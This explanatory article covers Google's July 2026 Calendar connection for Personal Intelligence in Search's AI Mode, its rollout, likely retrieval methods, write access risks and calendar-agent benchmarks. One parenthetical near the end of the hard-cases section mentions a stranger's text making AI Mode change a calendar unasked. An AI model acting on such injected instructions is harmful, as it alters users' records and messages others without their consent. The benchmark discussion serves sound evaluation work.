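# Google Calendar in Search's Personal Intelligence

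## The July 2026 launch and what led to it

In July 2026 Google began letting people in the United States connect Google Calendar to Google Search. The connection is part of Personal Intelligence, an opt-in feature that lets Google's AI products use a person's data from other Google services. Robby Stein, vice president of product for Google Search, announced it on the social network X. Southern (2026) reported the launch on 15 July in *Google Brings Calendar To Personal Intelligence In AI Mode*, an article for the trade publication Search Engine Journal.

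Stein said AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search, can now "add invites or other meetings to your Calendar directly" and take the user's schedule into account when it answers. Search Engine Journal gave the hypothetical example of someone who asks for dinner spots and gets an answer that allows for an evening already booked. Stein said the connection was live in the US and would come to more countries, but he gave no dates. *Personal Intelligence in Search now connects to Google Calendar* (Pal, 2026) described the same two functions a day later.

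Calendar was the first Personal Intelligence connection announced for AI Mode that could create entries as well as supply information, as Search Engine Journal pointed out. Gmail and Google Photos, which people could already connect, only supply information for AI Mode to refer to. Adding events requires permission to change a calendar, not just to view it.

### AI Mode, the Gemini app and Personal Intelligence

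AI Mode answers questions in prose with links, and users can then ask follow-up questions. It runs on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. According to Google's help page, AI Mode uses a technique called "query fan-out", which divides a question into subtopics, searches for all of them at once and combines the results into one response.

According to PPC Land (2026), Google first offered AI Mode in March 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers, opened it to all adults in the US that May, and had expanded it to more than 200 countries and territories by October. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026), a list of news from its annual developer conference in May, reports that AI Mode has more than one billion monthly users. That figure includes people who have not connected any personal data to it.

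The Gemini app, Google's chatbot, is a separate product from Search, with its own website and mobile app. It also has Personal Intelligence, but with its own settings, launch dates and list of countries where the feature is unavailable. Coverage often doesn't distinguish between the two, so readers need to check which product a statement about "Personal Intelligence" refers to.

Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*, the post that introduced the feature to Search, illustrates it with an example that uses Gmail rather than Calendar. Someone wants a coat for a coming trip. A flight confirmation in Gmail shows that the trip is to Chicago in March, and past purchases show which brands the person likes. AI Mode can then suggest windproof coats in roughly the right style without the person having to explain any of this.

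A connection is the user's permission for AI Mode to use one such service. The permission also covers other Google services, such as Maps and Flights. The user picks the services to connect in the Search personalization settings and can disconnect them later. Calendar was the third connection, after Gmail and Photos. Apart from these connections, AI Mode already personalizes answers using earlier searches and Maps activity if the user has turned on history and personalized recommendations.

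### From the Gemini app to Search

In December 2025, Nick Fox, Google's senior vice president responsible for Search and Maps, said personal context features in AI Mode were "still to come", according to Search Engine Journal's July report. Personal Intelligence appeared first in the Gemini app. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced it on 14 January as a US beta that could connect Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search.

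AI Mode followed eight days later, on 22 January, the date of Bloomberg's *Google Lets Users Tailor AI Search With Data From Photos, Email* (2026). The terms were much narrower. Google offered only Gmail and Photos, in English, to US subscribers on its AI Pro and AI Ultra plans, and labelled the whole thing experimental. (The timeline in PPC Land has a single launch on 14 January and ties it to AI Mode responses, which seems to be a case of the two products running together.)

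On 17 March, Google dropped the subscription requirement for Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in the US, according to its *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026). Stein announced on 6 May that paying subscribers worldwide would get the feature, according to Jetstream Blog's *AI Mode “Personal Intelligence” Goes Global* (2026). It reached subscribers in Japan around 8 May, according to Jetstream Blog's *Google AI Mode “Personal Intelligence” Now Available in Japan* (2026). At its developer conference on 19 May, Google also made the feature free outside the US. Google gave its reach as "nearly 200 countries and territories across 98 languages" and said that users would "soon" be able to connect Calendar.

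Google launched the Calendar connection in July 2026, about eight weeks after saying it would come "soon." This next connection was available only in the US, even though Google had expanded Personal Intelligence across most of the world that spring.

In the same week, Google launched a separate feature that is easy to confuse with the Calendar connection. Mistry and Araújo (2026), in *Connect more of your apps to Search*, announced on 16 July that US users could link outside services to AI Mode. With Instacart, a grocery delivery service, AI Mode can add the ingredients for a barbecue to the user's cart, and the user then checks out on Instacart's app or website. AI Mode can also save a playlist to YouTube Music. Because these links also let AI Mode change things in other services, Calendar was "first" only among the connections that supply personal context, and by a matter of days.

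### What was new about Calendar

Google's AI could read calendars well before July. By March 2026 the Gemini app had a connection called Google Workspace, which Google described on a help page as including the user's content in Gmail, Calendar and Drive. In May Google added Daily Brief to the app, an agent that it said goes through a subscriber's inbox, calendar and tasks overnight to prepare a digest of the day ahead. Daily Brief was first available to paying subscribers in the US who had connected their Google apps.

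Google had already used Calendar data in ordinary Search in 2013, when it began showing personal results with information from Gmail, Google Calendar and Google+, its social network at the time. TechRadar's *Google Search to add personal touch by tapping into your Gmail, Calendar* gave "What's my flight status?" as a typical question.

In 2013, the feature retrieved facts from the user's own records, such as flight details, while the 2026 version also uses personal data as background for other questions. When someone asks AI Mode for a restaurant, for example, their calendar may change the answer. AI Mode had been able to use Gmail and Photos this way since January. In July, Google added Calendar, along with the ability to write to it from the same conversation.

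### Who can use it

Stein mentioned the US but, in the words Search Engine Journal quoted, no conditions on age or account type. Google has set such conditions for connecting its apps to Search in general, and they presumably apply to Calendar too. If so, anyone connecting Calendar in July had to be in the US, be 18 or older, use a personal Google account, and have history and personalized recommendations turned on. A paid plan was no longer necessary.

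Google said in March that these connections were not available to "Workspace business, enterprise or education users", meaning people whose accounts come from an employer, a school or a similar organization. This restriction matters more for a calendar than for photos because many people keep their meetings in such accounts. The wording in the settings is confusing because Google also uses "Workspace" for the group of apps that includes Gmail and Calendar, so a person with a personal account could find themselves connecting "Google Workspace".

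According to Google's help page about connecting apps to Search, in April 2026 the feature was still limited to English-speaking users in the US with a paid plan and access to an AI Mode experiment, and Calendar was among the apps to come later. But Google had announced in March that people without a subscription could use the feature. Most likely, nobody had updated the help page. The announcements are the better guide, and the later expansion is consistent with them.

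The Calendar connection does not appear to have expanded beyond the US. In a post on 23 November about further connections, Stein listed Calendar among the apps that people could already connect, but the passages quoted in *Google Wants You To Connect More Apps To Search* (Schwartz, 2026) name no countries. The list is weak evidence of a wider release, particularly because Google had announced its earlier expansions.

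Europe's exclusion concerns Personal Intelligence as a whole. When Google expanded the Gemini app's version globally in April, it left out European markets, according to Android Authority's *Gemini's most personal feature is making its biggest expansion yet* (2026). They were still excluded in August, when Google's product page for the Gemini app, *Personal Intelligence*, listed the European Economic Area (the EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria as exceptions.

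For AI Mode, Google gave only the number of countries in May, not their names. AI Mode itself is available in most of Europe. The June 2026 list on its help page includes Switzerland, the UK and nearly every country in the European Economic Area, though not France. The section of that page about connecting apps gives a minimum age but lists no excluded countries. Someone in Germany or the UK could reasonably conclude that the feature was open to them.

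But a country can have AI Mode without having all of its features. The same help page has a shorter list of places where people can choose the Gemini 3 Pro model in AI Mode, which includes Switzerland and the UK but no country in the European Economic Area. Google also warned in April that people in some regions could not connect Photos. It remains unclear whether the "nearly 200" countries and territories that Google announced for Personal Intelligence in May include the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The full list for AI Mode has a little over 230, and removing the places that the Gemini app's version excludes leaves roughly 200. This is at most a hint that these countries are missing from Personal Intelligence in Search, because other combinations of missing countries would produce the same total. Google has announced the Calendar connection only for the US, so the question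 doesn't yet affect it.

### Additions since July

In November Google widened the range of personal data again. Stein (2026), in *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours*, announced that users could connect Google Wallet, Google's app for payment cards and passes, to Personal Intelligence in AI Mode. The rollout began on 23 November, with Drive and the Gemini app to follow "in the coming weeks". Wallet resembles Gmail and Photos more than Calendar. Schenck (2026), in *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence*, wrote that AI Mode can read information about a person's spending, for instance to suggest better use of credit card rewards, but cannot access the money.

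Connecting the Gemini app would bring a person's chats with the chatbot into Search. Schenck wrote that AI Mode could already see a user's Gemini history, but Schwartz quoted Stein as saying that people could already share their Search history with the Gemini app and would soon be able to share their Gemini history with Search. Stein also announced links to more outside services that month. Adobe, Calm and Peloton were announced on 13 November, followed a week later by Target, the credit bureau Experian, the tax preparer H&R Block and several supermarket chains, with the second group starting in the US.

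Google may intend to go much further. On 30 November, Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search To Become Personal Knowledge Agent*, relayed a Business Insider report about an internal document from October. In it, Liz Reid, the head of Search, described to some employees how the product should develop, with the goal of becoming a "personal knowledge agent". According to McNeal (2026), in *Google wants to transform Search into a proactive ‘personal knowledge agent’*, this means Search would adapt to the user and could eventually act on their behalf, and people would have to share more personal information than they do now. The plan was leaked, and Google has not announced it as a product.

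## How AI Mode uses a calendar to answer a question

*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) is Google's fullest public account of how its AI uses personal data. It describes how a Gemini model looks up a user's emails and photos when a question requires them. It was published in January 2026, six months before Google added the Calendar connection and before the feature reached AI Mode.

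Google does not appear to have published a technical account of the Calendar connection, so any description of how it works relies heavily on inference from this paper, Google's help pages and executives' remarks. That inference is reasonable up to a point, because Venkatachary's diagram shows the Gemini app and Search sharing a model and a "Personal Intelligence engine", with room for sources besides Gmail and Photos. But calendar data differs from email, and parts of the process probably work differently for it.

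The system first determines whether a question needs personal data. If it does, the model sends requests to the engine, which returns selected items. The model then reasons over those items and web results, and writes an answer.

### Deciding whether a question needs personal data

Previously, Gemini app users could tell the app where to look, for example by tagging "@Gmail" in a question to get flight details from their email. With Personal Intelligence, according to Venkatachary, the system itself separates general questions from personal ones. Google's product page for the Gemini app says that Gemini checks whether the user's custom instructions, past chats or connected apps could help with the answer. Google has not explained how this check works, or whether the main model or a smaller program carries it out.

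It is easy to tell that "When is my dentist appointment?" requires the user's own records and that a question about the capital of Peru does not. "Where should I eat tonight?" is harder because it can be answered without the calendar and doesn't mention a schedule, so AI Mode has to infer that the user's free time matters. If it infers wrongly, the user gets an ordinary list of restaurants and may never notice that AI Mode didn't use the calendar. Checking the calendar for every question would avoid this, but it would make answers slower and bring in irrelevant appointments.

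Google may eventually do something close to that anyway. Venkatachary wrote that the company is moving towards products that receive some personal information as a "continuous stream of context" for every interaction. The model could then have the evening's appointments in its context before the user asked anything. It is unclear whether AI Mode uses Calendar this way or looks up events each time.

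### Finding the relevant items

A Gemini model gets information from a user's inbox or calendar by making a tool call, which is a request to another program, because the model itself does not contain that data. The model writes the request in a fixed format, and the other program runs it and returns the results as text. The model can then make further calls based on them.

Venkatachary illustrates this with a user who asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip. The model searches recent emails for details of the trip and past restaurant reservations for what the user likes. The flight's arrival time and the user's saved places can also matter. The user mentions only the trip and the hotel, so the model has to infer that the other information is relevant.

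AI Mode can answer "When is my meeting?" from one calendar entry, but "Where should I eat tonight?" requires it to find several entries and reason about what they imply. Woodward described both kinds of task when he introduced Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app, using the example of buying tires for the family minivan. Gemini found the license plate number in a photo. It also found photos of road trips to Oklahoma and inferred from them that it should suggest all-weather tires.

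Venkatachary names dense retrieval as the search technique. It finds items by meaning, so a search for "restaurant" can return an email that reads "Your table for two is confirmed", which a keyword search would miss. An embedding model converts every email and the search request into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. The model is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists, and the system returns the emails whose lists are closest to the request's list.

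A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. If every list has been scaled to length 1, this is simply the sum of the products of matching numbers, and the highest possible score is 1. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the request "places to eat" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), the email about the table has (0.6, 0.8), and a reminder about a tax return has (0.6, −0.8):

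- Request and table booking: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- Request and tax reminder: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × (−0.8) = 0

The system would return the booking, although it shares no words with the request.

Such a search can turn up emails that are years old. In an April interview covered by PPC Land (2026), Nick Fox, the head of Search and Maps, described skiing in poor visibility and asking AI Mode which goggle lenses to use. It found a gift receipt that Fox's wife had emailed years earlier, which listed two sets of lenses, and combined it with the weather forecast to recommend one of them. Fox did not say which search technique found the email, but dense retrieval suits this sort of item.

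Search by meaning is less well suited to a calendar. Suppose someone wants dinner tonight and has a call at 20:30. An entry titled "Call with Sam" has almost nothing to do with food, so a search by meaning would rank it low and might put last month's birthday dinner at the top. The call matters because of when it happens, so the sensible tool call would retrieve every entry between, say, 17:00 and midnight. An ordinary database can do that without embeddings. Google hasn't said that AI Mode retrieves entries by time, but it is hard to see how the feature could be reliable otherwise. Searching by meaning would still help with questions such as "When did I last see the physio?", where the user doesn't know the date and the entry may have a different title.

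### Fitting the data into the context window

Whatever the engine finds has to fit into the model's context window, the amount of text and other data it can take in at once. The window of Gemini 3, the model series Google was using in January, held one million tokens, about the length of several long novels. Venkatachary wrote that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed it "by orders of magnitude". This is plausible, since an inbox of 100,000 emails averaging 500 tokens each would hold 50 million tokens, fifty times the window, even without photos.

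Google calls its solution context packing. Venkatachary describes it as identifying suitable pieces of information and synthesizing them into the model's working memory. According to the April copy of Google's help page for Search, AI Mode may answer using summaries, excerpts and inferences drawn from the user's emails, files and media. If an email or file is brief or especially relevant, the "summary" may be the whole thing.

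Calendars are much smaller. As an illustration, take someone with 2,000 events and allow 60 tokens for each, enough for a title, a date, times and a place:

2,000 × 60 = 120,000 tokens

This is 12 percent of a one-million-token window, so the person's entire calendar would fit. If someone pasted agendas and guest lists into every event, the entries might average 600 tokens, and the total of 1.2 million would not fit. Either way, answering a question about tonight requires only tonight's entries, perhaps half a dozen.

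Picking the right entries and keeping their details intact therefore matters more than space, which is rarely a problem with a calendar. Condensing entries is a particular risk. "Busy in the early evening" is a fair summary of a meeting that ends at 18:30, but it doesn't tell someone booking a table when they will be free. Most calendar entries are short, so they would avoid this problem if Google passes them on whole, as it does with some short emails.

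Selecting relevant information is also getting harder as people connect more services, because an evening's two or three appointments become a smaller part of what AI Mode has to choose from. Schenck reported that once the Drive connection arrives, people will be able to put all their files in Drive and have AI Mode analyze them, for instance to prepare for tax season. AI Mode is also due to take more account of a user's recent searches.

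### Adding results from the web

Venkatachary's paper covers how AI Mode uses personal data but gives little detail about how it uses the web. For web information, AI Mode relies on query fan-out, which Fox said can mean "tens, maybe hundreds, maybe even thousands" of searches for one question, according to PPC Land. SiliconANGLE (2026) described the Gmail and Photos connections as additional sources for AI Mode, alongside the public web.

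AI Mode sometimes has to look up personal data before it searches the web. In an example on Google's help page, a user asks for restaurants for an upcoming trip and gets suggestions close to the hotel. AI Mode can't search near the hotel until it has found the reservation. With a calendar, either order could work. AI Mode could check the schedule and then search for places that serve a quick dinner, or it could search for good restaurants and discard the ones that don't fit the schedule. Checking the schedule first seems better, because a general search for the best restaurants nearby might return only places that serve long, formal meals. Google has not said which order AI Mode uses.

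A calendar adds fixed appointments to the practical constraints that AI Mode can consider. Fox's own examples show it handling other constraints and don't mention a calendar. In one, Fox wanted a last-minute table for two in San Francisco on a Friday night. AI Mode searched several booking platforms, compared the available tables with Fox's preferences and previous visits, and returned a ranked list. Fox said this took 30 seconds instead of about 20 minutes. In another, Fox wanted to watch the sunset on a family holiday, and the answer depended on the time of sunset, the drive to each beach, the parking and a margin for delays.

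### A worked example: dinner between two appointments

In a hypothetical example, a user at the office asks AI Mode for somewhere nearby to have dinner tonight. The user's calendar shows a meeting until 18:30 and a call at 20:30. The restaurants AI Mode is considering are 20 minutes away.

There are 120 minutes between the meeting and the call. The user could reach a restaurant at 18:50 and would have to leave at 20:10 to be back in time:

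120 − 20 − 20 = 80 minutes

That is enough time for a bowl of noodles or a fairly quick two-course dinner, but a two-hour tasting menu would fit only if the restaurant were in the same building.

| Where it comes from | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| The calendar | The meeting ends at 18:30 and the call starts at 20:30. The meeting entry may also include a location. |
| The web and Google Maps | Restaurants in the area, opening hours, free tables, the length of the tasting menu and the 20-minute journey. |
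| The model's own inference | The user will attend both appointments, will leave from the office, and has to be back there for the call. This leaves 80 minutes for dinner. |

Most of the possible errors are in the last row, because a calendar records appointments but not how the user plans to handle them. If the user takes the call on a phone outside the restaurant, there is no return journey and dinner can last 100 minutes. If the meeting overruns by 15 minutes, only 65 minutes remain. If the user never intended to join the call, the evening is free and the tasting menu is possible. A careful answer would include its main assumption, for example that the user needs to be back at the office by 20:30, so the user can correct it in a follow-up.

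The model also can't use the same time window for every restaurant, because travel times differ. A restaurant five minutes away leaves 110 minutes to eat, while one 35 minutes away leaves 50. The model therefore has to check each restaurant in the web results against the calendar.

Real calendars are more complicated than this example. A weekly meeting may be stored as a single entry with a repeat rule, so the system has to work out from the rule that there is a meeting tonight. An all-day entry such as "Mum's birthday" doesn't make the user unavailable, but it might be a good reason to choose a nicer restaurant. Someone who is traveling may have entries from two time zones. Language models can make mistakes with dates and times even in simpler cases, and in January Google listed mixing up timelines among the known errors.

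Google has not shown AI Mode doing this kind of arithmetic with a calendar. In his announcement, Robby Stein promised only that answers would take the user's schedule into account, and the example in Search Engine Journal involves only checking whether the evening is already booked. According to the same article, Calendar differs from the earlier connections because it affects answers through timing more than through interests. A person's taste in food changes slowly, but their schedule can change from day to day, so the same question could rightly produce different lists on Tuesday and Wednesday.

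### Speed, depth and the current model

These lookups take time, and Venkatachary describes a trade-off between speed and quality. Google manages it partly by not personalizing every answer, so general questions get a faster response. With a more personal question, the user may see a "Personalizing" or "Personal Intelligence" indicator while the model retrieves data and reasons over it. People using the slower models in the Gemini app can select "Answer now" to shorten the wait.

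The feature launched in AI Mode with its own version of the indicator, which had labels for checking connected apps and for applying Personal Intelligence, according to 9to5Google's *AI Mode rolling out Personal Intelligence to make Google Search ‘uniquely yours’*. In late January, Google added icons to AI Mode's answers that show which apps contributed, as PPC Land reported, and users can tap them like citations. These checks are useful but limited. In the dinner example, an icon could lead the user to the 20:30 call, but it wouldn't show that the model had assumed a trip back to the office.

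The need for speed may also affect the web results. PPC Land also reported on experiments by DEJAN, a search marketing agency, which suggest that AI Mode draws on a separate store of content called FastSearch instead of the full index behind ordinary Search. Court documents from Google's antitrust case describe FastSearch as retrieving fewer documents to respond faster. This hardly matters for a restaurant's cuisine or location, but table availability changes by the minute. Fox's account of AI Mode going to the booking platforms suggests that it can get at least that information from them.

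The model behind AI Mode has changed since Venkatachary's paper. On 12 November 2026, Google made Gemini 4 Hydrogen the default for all users (Southern, *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*, 2026). Hydrogen puts speed ahead of deep reasoning, according to Gizchina's *Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen Launches with Faster AI and Smarter Search* (2026). Google still presents it as an improvement for Search, and says it is better at tool calling and at dealing with every part of a question (Newsroom America, *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide*, 2026).

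Both improvements would help with calendar questions if they also apply there. *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search* (Sood, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a light laptop that has a long battery life and can edit video, and who can now put all three requirements into one question. An appointment at 20:30 is like another requirement that the user hasn't typed.

In early December, Google added Gemini 4 Neon to AI Mode as an option for AI Pro and Ultra subscribers, according to *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers* (Schwartz, 2026). The menu presents Hydrogen as the model for everyday help, Neon for deeper analysis and Gemini 4 Carbon for the most complex work, according to *Google Brings Gemini 4 Neon to Search AI Mode* (Faisal, 2026). Neon's context window holds one million tokens, according to *谷歌搜索引擎接入Gemini 4 Neon，AI Mode可手动切换模型* (2026), from the Chinese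 technology site IT之家. Gemini 3's window was the same size in January, so Neon needs context packing just as much.

Google has not published a comparison of how these models handle a calendar. Hydrogen is probably good enough for fitting one dinner between two appointments. Planning a four-day visit from relatives around a full working week means keeping track of many more dates and times, so a subscriber might find Neon or Carbon worth the longer wait.

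## The difference between reading a calendar and changing it

After picking a restaurant, the user in the dinner example might ask AI Mode to "put it in my calendar". Until then, AI Mode has needed only read access, which lets it look at data. To add the dinner, it needs write access, which lets it add or change data. If AI Mode misreads the calendar, it may recommend a tasting menu that the user has no time for, but the user can object in a follow-up. A mistake it writes to the calendar stays there after the conversation ends, and the user may plan the rest of the week around it.

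Changing a calendar also requires choices that reading it doesn't. When someone asks whether they are free "next Friday", AI Mode can answer for both Fridays they might mean. To create an event, it needs one date, one start time and one calendar, so it must either ask the user or choose.

Search Engine Journal singled out Calendar at the launch because Gmail and Photos need only read access. Calendar may still be the only Personal Intelligence connection in AI Mode with write access, since Wallet also only supplies information, according to Schenck's description.

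### Four acts that are easy to confuse

People use "put it in the calendar" loosely, and it can refer to acts with quite different consequences:

- Noting an event on one's own calendar changes only the user's record of their plans.
- Inviting other people sends them a message and asks for a reply.
- Editing or deleting an event overwrites or removes information that was already there, and guests may get an email about it.
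- Booking with a business commits someone else, such as a restaurant that holds a table.

An entry that reads "Dinner, 18:50" doesn't reserve a table, however official it looks next to the day's meetings.

Robby Stein's announcement clearly covers adding an event to the calendar, but the word "invites" makes it unclear whether AI Mode can also contact guests. It might send invitations, or it might take an invitation the user has received and add it to their calendar. The second reading fits better, because Stein said the invites go in the user's own calendar. In the quoted words, Stein did not mention editing, deleting or booking.

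AI Mode helps with bookings through other features. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Gains 3 New Agentic Capabilities* (2025), Stein announced help with event tickets and with beauty and wellness appointments in November 2025, a few months after restaurant reservations, for US users who had opted into Google's experimental Labs program. Holt reported in *Google brings trip-planning features to Search's AI Mode* (2026) that hotel booking followed in August 2026. A user could presumably book a table with one feature and note the dinner with another, but Google has not documented whether AI Mode transfers the details between them.

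### What Google's earlier tools could do

Gemini could add events to calendars more than a year and a half before the AI Mode launch. In November 2024, Google (2024) announced that Gemini in Gmail, an assistant in a panel beside the inbox, could create events such as a yoga class every Monday and Wednesday at 9:00. It could not add or remove guests, turn the contents of an email into an event, or find a free slot.

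Google later lifted some of these limits. By May 2025, Gemini in Gmail could also edit and delete events on phones, according to Google (2025). That August, Google brought an "Add to calendar" button to the mobile app (Google, 2025). The button appears when Gemini detects an event in an email. When the user presses it, a panel confirms that the event is in the calendar.

The Gemini app has the most detailed documentation. According to the March 2026 copy of Google's help page *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps*, users can create, rename, reschedule and cancel events. The app cannot invite anyone or change the location or description of an existing event.

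| Act | Gemini in Gmail | Gemini app, March 2026 | Calendar in AI Mode, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noting an event | Since November 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Inviting other people | Not in November 2024 | No | Unclear |
| Editing or deleting an event | On phones since May 2025 | Yes, with exceptions | Not mentioned |

Google has not explained why it didn't allow guest invitations. It may have been cautious because invitations reach people who never asked an AI for anything. If AI Mode can send invitations, it goes further than the Gemini app did four months earlier, and Google would probably have publicized that more.

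### Confirmation, undo and shared calendars

How much harm a wrong entry can do depends on whether AI Mode shows the event before saving it, whether the user can undo it, and which calendar it goes on. None of these details is documented for Calendar in AI Mode. The April copy of Google's help page for Search predates the connection and covers only reading. It advises users to correct a mistaken answer with a follow-up, but an answer is easier to correct than an event, and it is unclear whether a follow-up can remove an event.

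Google does describe an undo for the Gemini app. After creating an event, the app shows a notification with an Undo option and links to the event below its response. The user can't undo an event this way if they created it while Gemini Live, the app's voice mode, was running in the background. Undo also can't recall an email already sent to guests because an event changed.

The app puts new events on the user's default calendar unless they name another, and it can write to shared calendars on request. AI Mode may well work the same way because the two products share so much, but they have separate settings and help pages, so users can't count on AI Mode having the Undo button.

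### The connected apps of 16 July

For comparison, Google announced links to outside services in the same week, including one that lets AI Mode fill an Instacart cart but leaves the checkout to the user. Android Central's *Instacart, YouTube Music join a Connected Apps expansion in Google's AI Mode* reports that AI Mode first asks which store the user prefers. If it then adds twelve onions instead of two, the user has a chance to notice before paying.

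Adding a calendar event involves no checkout, so the event takes effect as soon as it is created unless AI Mode shows a draft first. eWeek's *Google Brings Third-Party Apps Into Search AI Mode for Everyday Tasks* (2026) reported that users still approve purchases "and other consequential actions", but it was describing the connected apps, not Calendar. The only approval step in Mistry and Araújo's announcement is the Instacart checkout. They describe saving a playlist to YouTube Music as instant.

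Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Mode Now Connects To Your Apps* distinguishes Personal Intelligence, which brings context in, from connected apps, which send requests out. That distinction fits Gmail and Instacart, but Calendar does both. A person who thinks of Personal Intelligence as background information for better answers could overlook that connecting Calendar also lets AI Mode change it.

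### Hard cases

Dates in a request can be ambiguous. On a Wednesday, "next Friday" may mean in two days or in nine, and "Saturday at midnight" may mean the start of Saturday or the end. AI Mode could ask which the user means, as it does about the grocery store. If it guesses wrong, a user who checks the entry can fix it in seconds, but one who doesn't may arrive at the restaurant a week late.

Suppose someone in New York asks AI Mode to add a call "at 3 with the London office". If they mean 15:00 in London, the call is at 10:00 in New York for most of the year, but at 11:00 in the last week of October 2026, after British clocks go back and before American ones do. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) introduces a benchmark of such problems, including clock changes and unusual offsets like Nepal's 5 hours 45 minutes. On 500 realistically worded questions, GPT-5-nano gave the exact answer 73.2 percent of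 the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 57.8 percent. More than 95 percent of each model's answers had a valid format, so few of the errors came from formatting. But these are small, older models, and the benchmark concentrates on awkward cases. A calendar program can also do the conversion itself if the model supplies the city the user means.

Existing calendar entries can also be misleading. *AutomationBench* (2026), a set of office tasks for AI agents, includes an event whose description mentions "2:00 PM PST" but whose start time is 19:00 UTC, which is 11:00 AM PST. An agent has to use the start time and ignore the description. A person reading the entry might well get this wrong.

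If a user asks AI Mode to add a dinner that is already in the calendar under another title, the duplicate is a nuisance but does little damage. It is worse if the user wants to move the dinner and ends up with entries on both Wednesday and Thursday. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was told to reschedule an event but created a new one and left the original in place. The paper's remedy was a written reminder for later tasks, telling the agent to check the calendar afterwards and make sure the old event was gone. If AI Mode can add events but not delete them, as a narrow reading of Stein's announcement suggests, it can't finish this job and the user has to remove the old entry.

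In a family that shares a calendar, the Gemini app's rule means a child's dentist appointment goes on the parent's default calendar unless the parent names the shared one. If the parent forgets to, the other parent doesn't see the appointment, and nobody picks the child up. The opposite mistake is putting "Buy Anna's birthday present" on the calendar that Anna reads. Deleting the entry doesn't help if she has already seen it.

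A calendar assistant can invite the wrong person. Suppose a user with two contacts called Sam asks for a meeting with Sam about another colleague's performance, and the wrong Sam gets an email with that subject in the title. The user can cancel the meeting, but that may well send the wrong Sam a second email. The Gemini app avoids this error by not inviting anyone.

So an undo button can restore the calendar, but it can't take back what other people have read or done in the meantime. A wrong entry on a private calendar is fully reversible until the user acts on it. Once guests or family members have seen it, part of the damage is permanent. Deletions are a special case, because nothing in the calendar prompts the user to notice that something is missing. (A stranger's text might also cause AI Mode to make a change that the user never asked for, which is a security problem as much as an accuracy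 one.)

### How accurately models change calendars

No published benchmark tests Calendar in AI Mode. The closest is probably *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026), because it includes a replica of Google Calendar's programming interface. It tested nine models on 224 office tasks, 60 of them calendar tasks. In one task, the agent must create a shared calendar for a stargazing group, give a co-organizer write access, schedule a watch party for "this Saturday at midnight", find a time when another member is free, and delete a canceled event.

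The benchmark compares the calendar before and after the agent's work. Each task has a list of required changes, and the score is the percentage of these that the agent achieved, except that any unexpected change reduces the whole task to zero. Suppose an agent attempts two tasks with five required changes each. It makes four of the five in one task and does nothing else. In the other it makes all five but also alters an unrelated meeting. Its score is:

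(4 + 0) / (5 + 5) = 40 percent

This rule is harsh but sensible for write access, because an assistant that adds the dinner but also moves a meeting has done more harm than good.

The nine models scored between 41.4 and 87.5 on the calendar tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, the only Google model, scored 62.2, compared with 80.3 on file management. Pysklo and colleagues suggest that reasoning about time and availability is particularly difficult. But the tasks are much harder than adding a dinner to a calendar. They need about six requests to the calendar on average, and 93 percent involve updating something. In these runs, the models also worked without documentation for the interface, which a Google product is unlikely to have to do. Gemini 3 Flash is also a generation older than AI Mode's current default model.

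*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model configurations from OpenAI and Anthropic on 206 email and calendar tasks at Microsoft. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 33.5 percent of the tasks, even though 99.7 percent of its tool calls ran without an error. A call can succeed even when the agent picks the wrong record or stops halfway. Likewise, the message "the event has been added" means that the calendar accepted an event, but users still have to check that it is the right one.

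Reading a calendar was only slightly easier than writing to it for the three configurations whose calendar results Singh and colleagues highlight. Together, the configurations passed 6 of 36 attempts at reading tasks and 4 of 36 at writing tasks. These numbers are tiny, each configuration ran once, and the grading had known flaws, so the low pass rates are a poor guide to how often a calendar assistant fails. Still, they give no reason to think that a model that misreads a calendar will write to it correctly, and a model has to read the calendar first to avoid a clash or a duplicate.

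### Does write access turn Search into an agent?

An agent, in this context, is software that acts for its user. The argument that Calendar makes Search one can be set out like this:

1. Software that changes something outside the conversation, on its user's behalf, is acting for that user.
2. With write access to Calendar, AI Mode adds events on the user's behalf.
3. Those events exist outside the conversation, where the user and sometimes other people rely on them.
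4. Therefore AI Mode is an agent, at least while it is adding an event.

The weak point is the broad definition of acting. Many websites have a button that adds a concert to the visitor's calendar, and nobody calls the button an agent. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews Testing Add To Calendar Feature* that Google was testing a similar link in October 2026, on event dates in AI Overviews, the AI summaries in ordinary search results, though he could not reproduce it. With a link, the user chooses the event and clicks. An agent should make some of the decisions about how to carry out a request. AI Mode plausibly meets this stricter test when someone says "put that in my calendar" after a long conversation, because it has to work out what "that" is, when it starts and how long it lasts.

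Adding an event to a calendar can still count as acting when the change is minor and easy to reverse, as it does when a human assistant writes in a diary. A common objection is that such a change is too trivial to be called that. This seems right about the stakes of a private entry, but the objection is weaker when the entry reaches other people. It also assumes that the change is easy to undo, and Google has documented an easy way to do this for the Gemini app but not for AI Mode.

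Google was already turning Search into an agent before it added Calendar, which was a small further step rather than the start of the change. AI Mode was helping with restaurant reservations in 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Jarvis Approaching* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Search would become an "agent manager", with users completing tasks and having "many threads running". *Google Rolls Out AI Mode Information Agents To Ultra Subscribers* (Southern, 2026) reported that in June, a month before the Calendar launch, Google made what it calls "information agents" available to AI Ultra subscribers in AI Mode.

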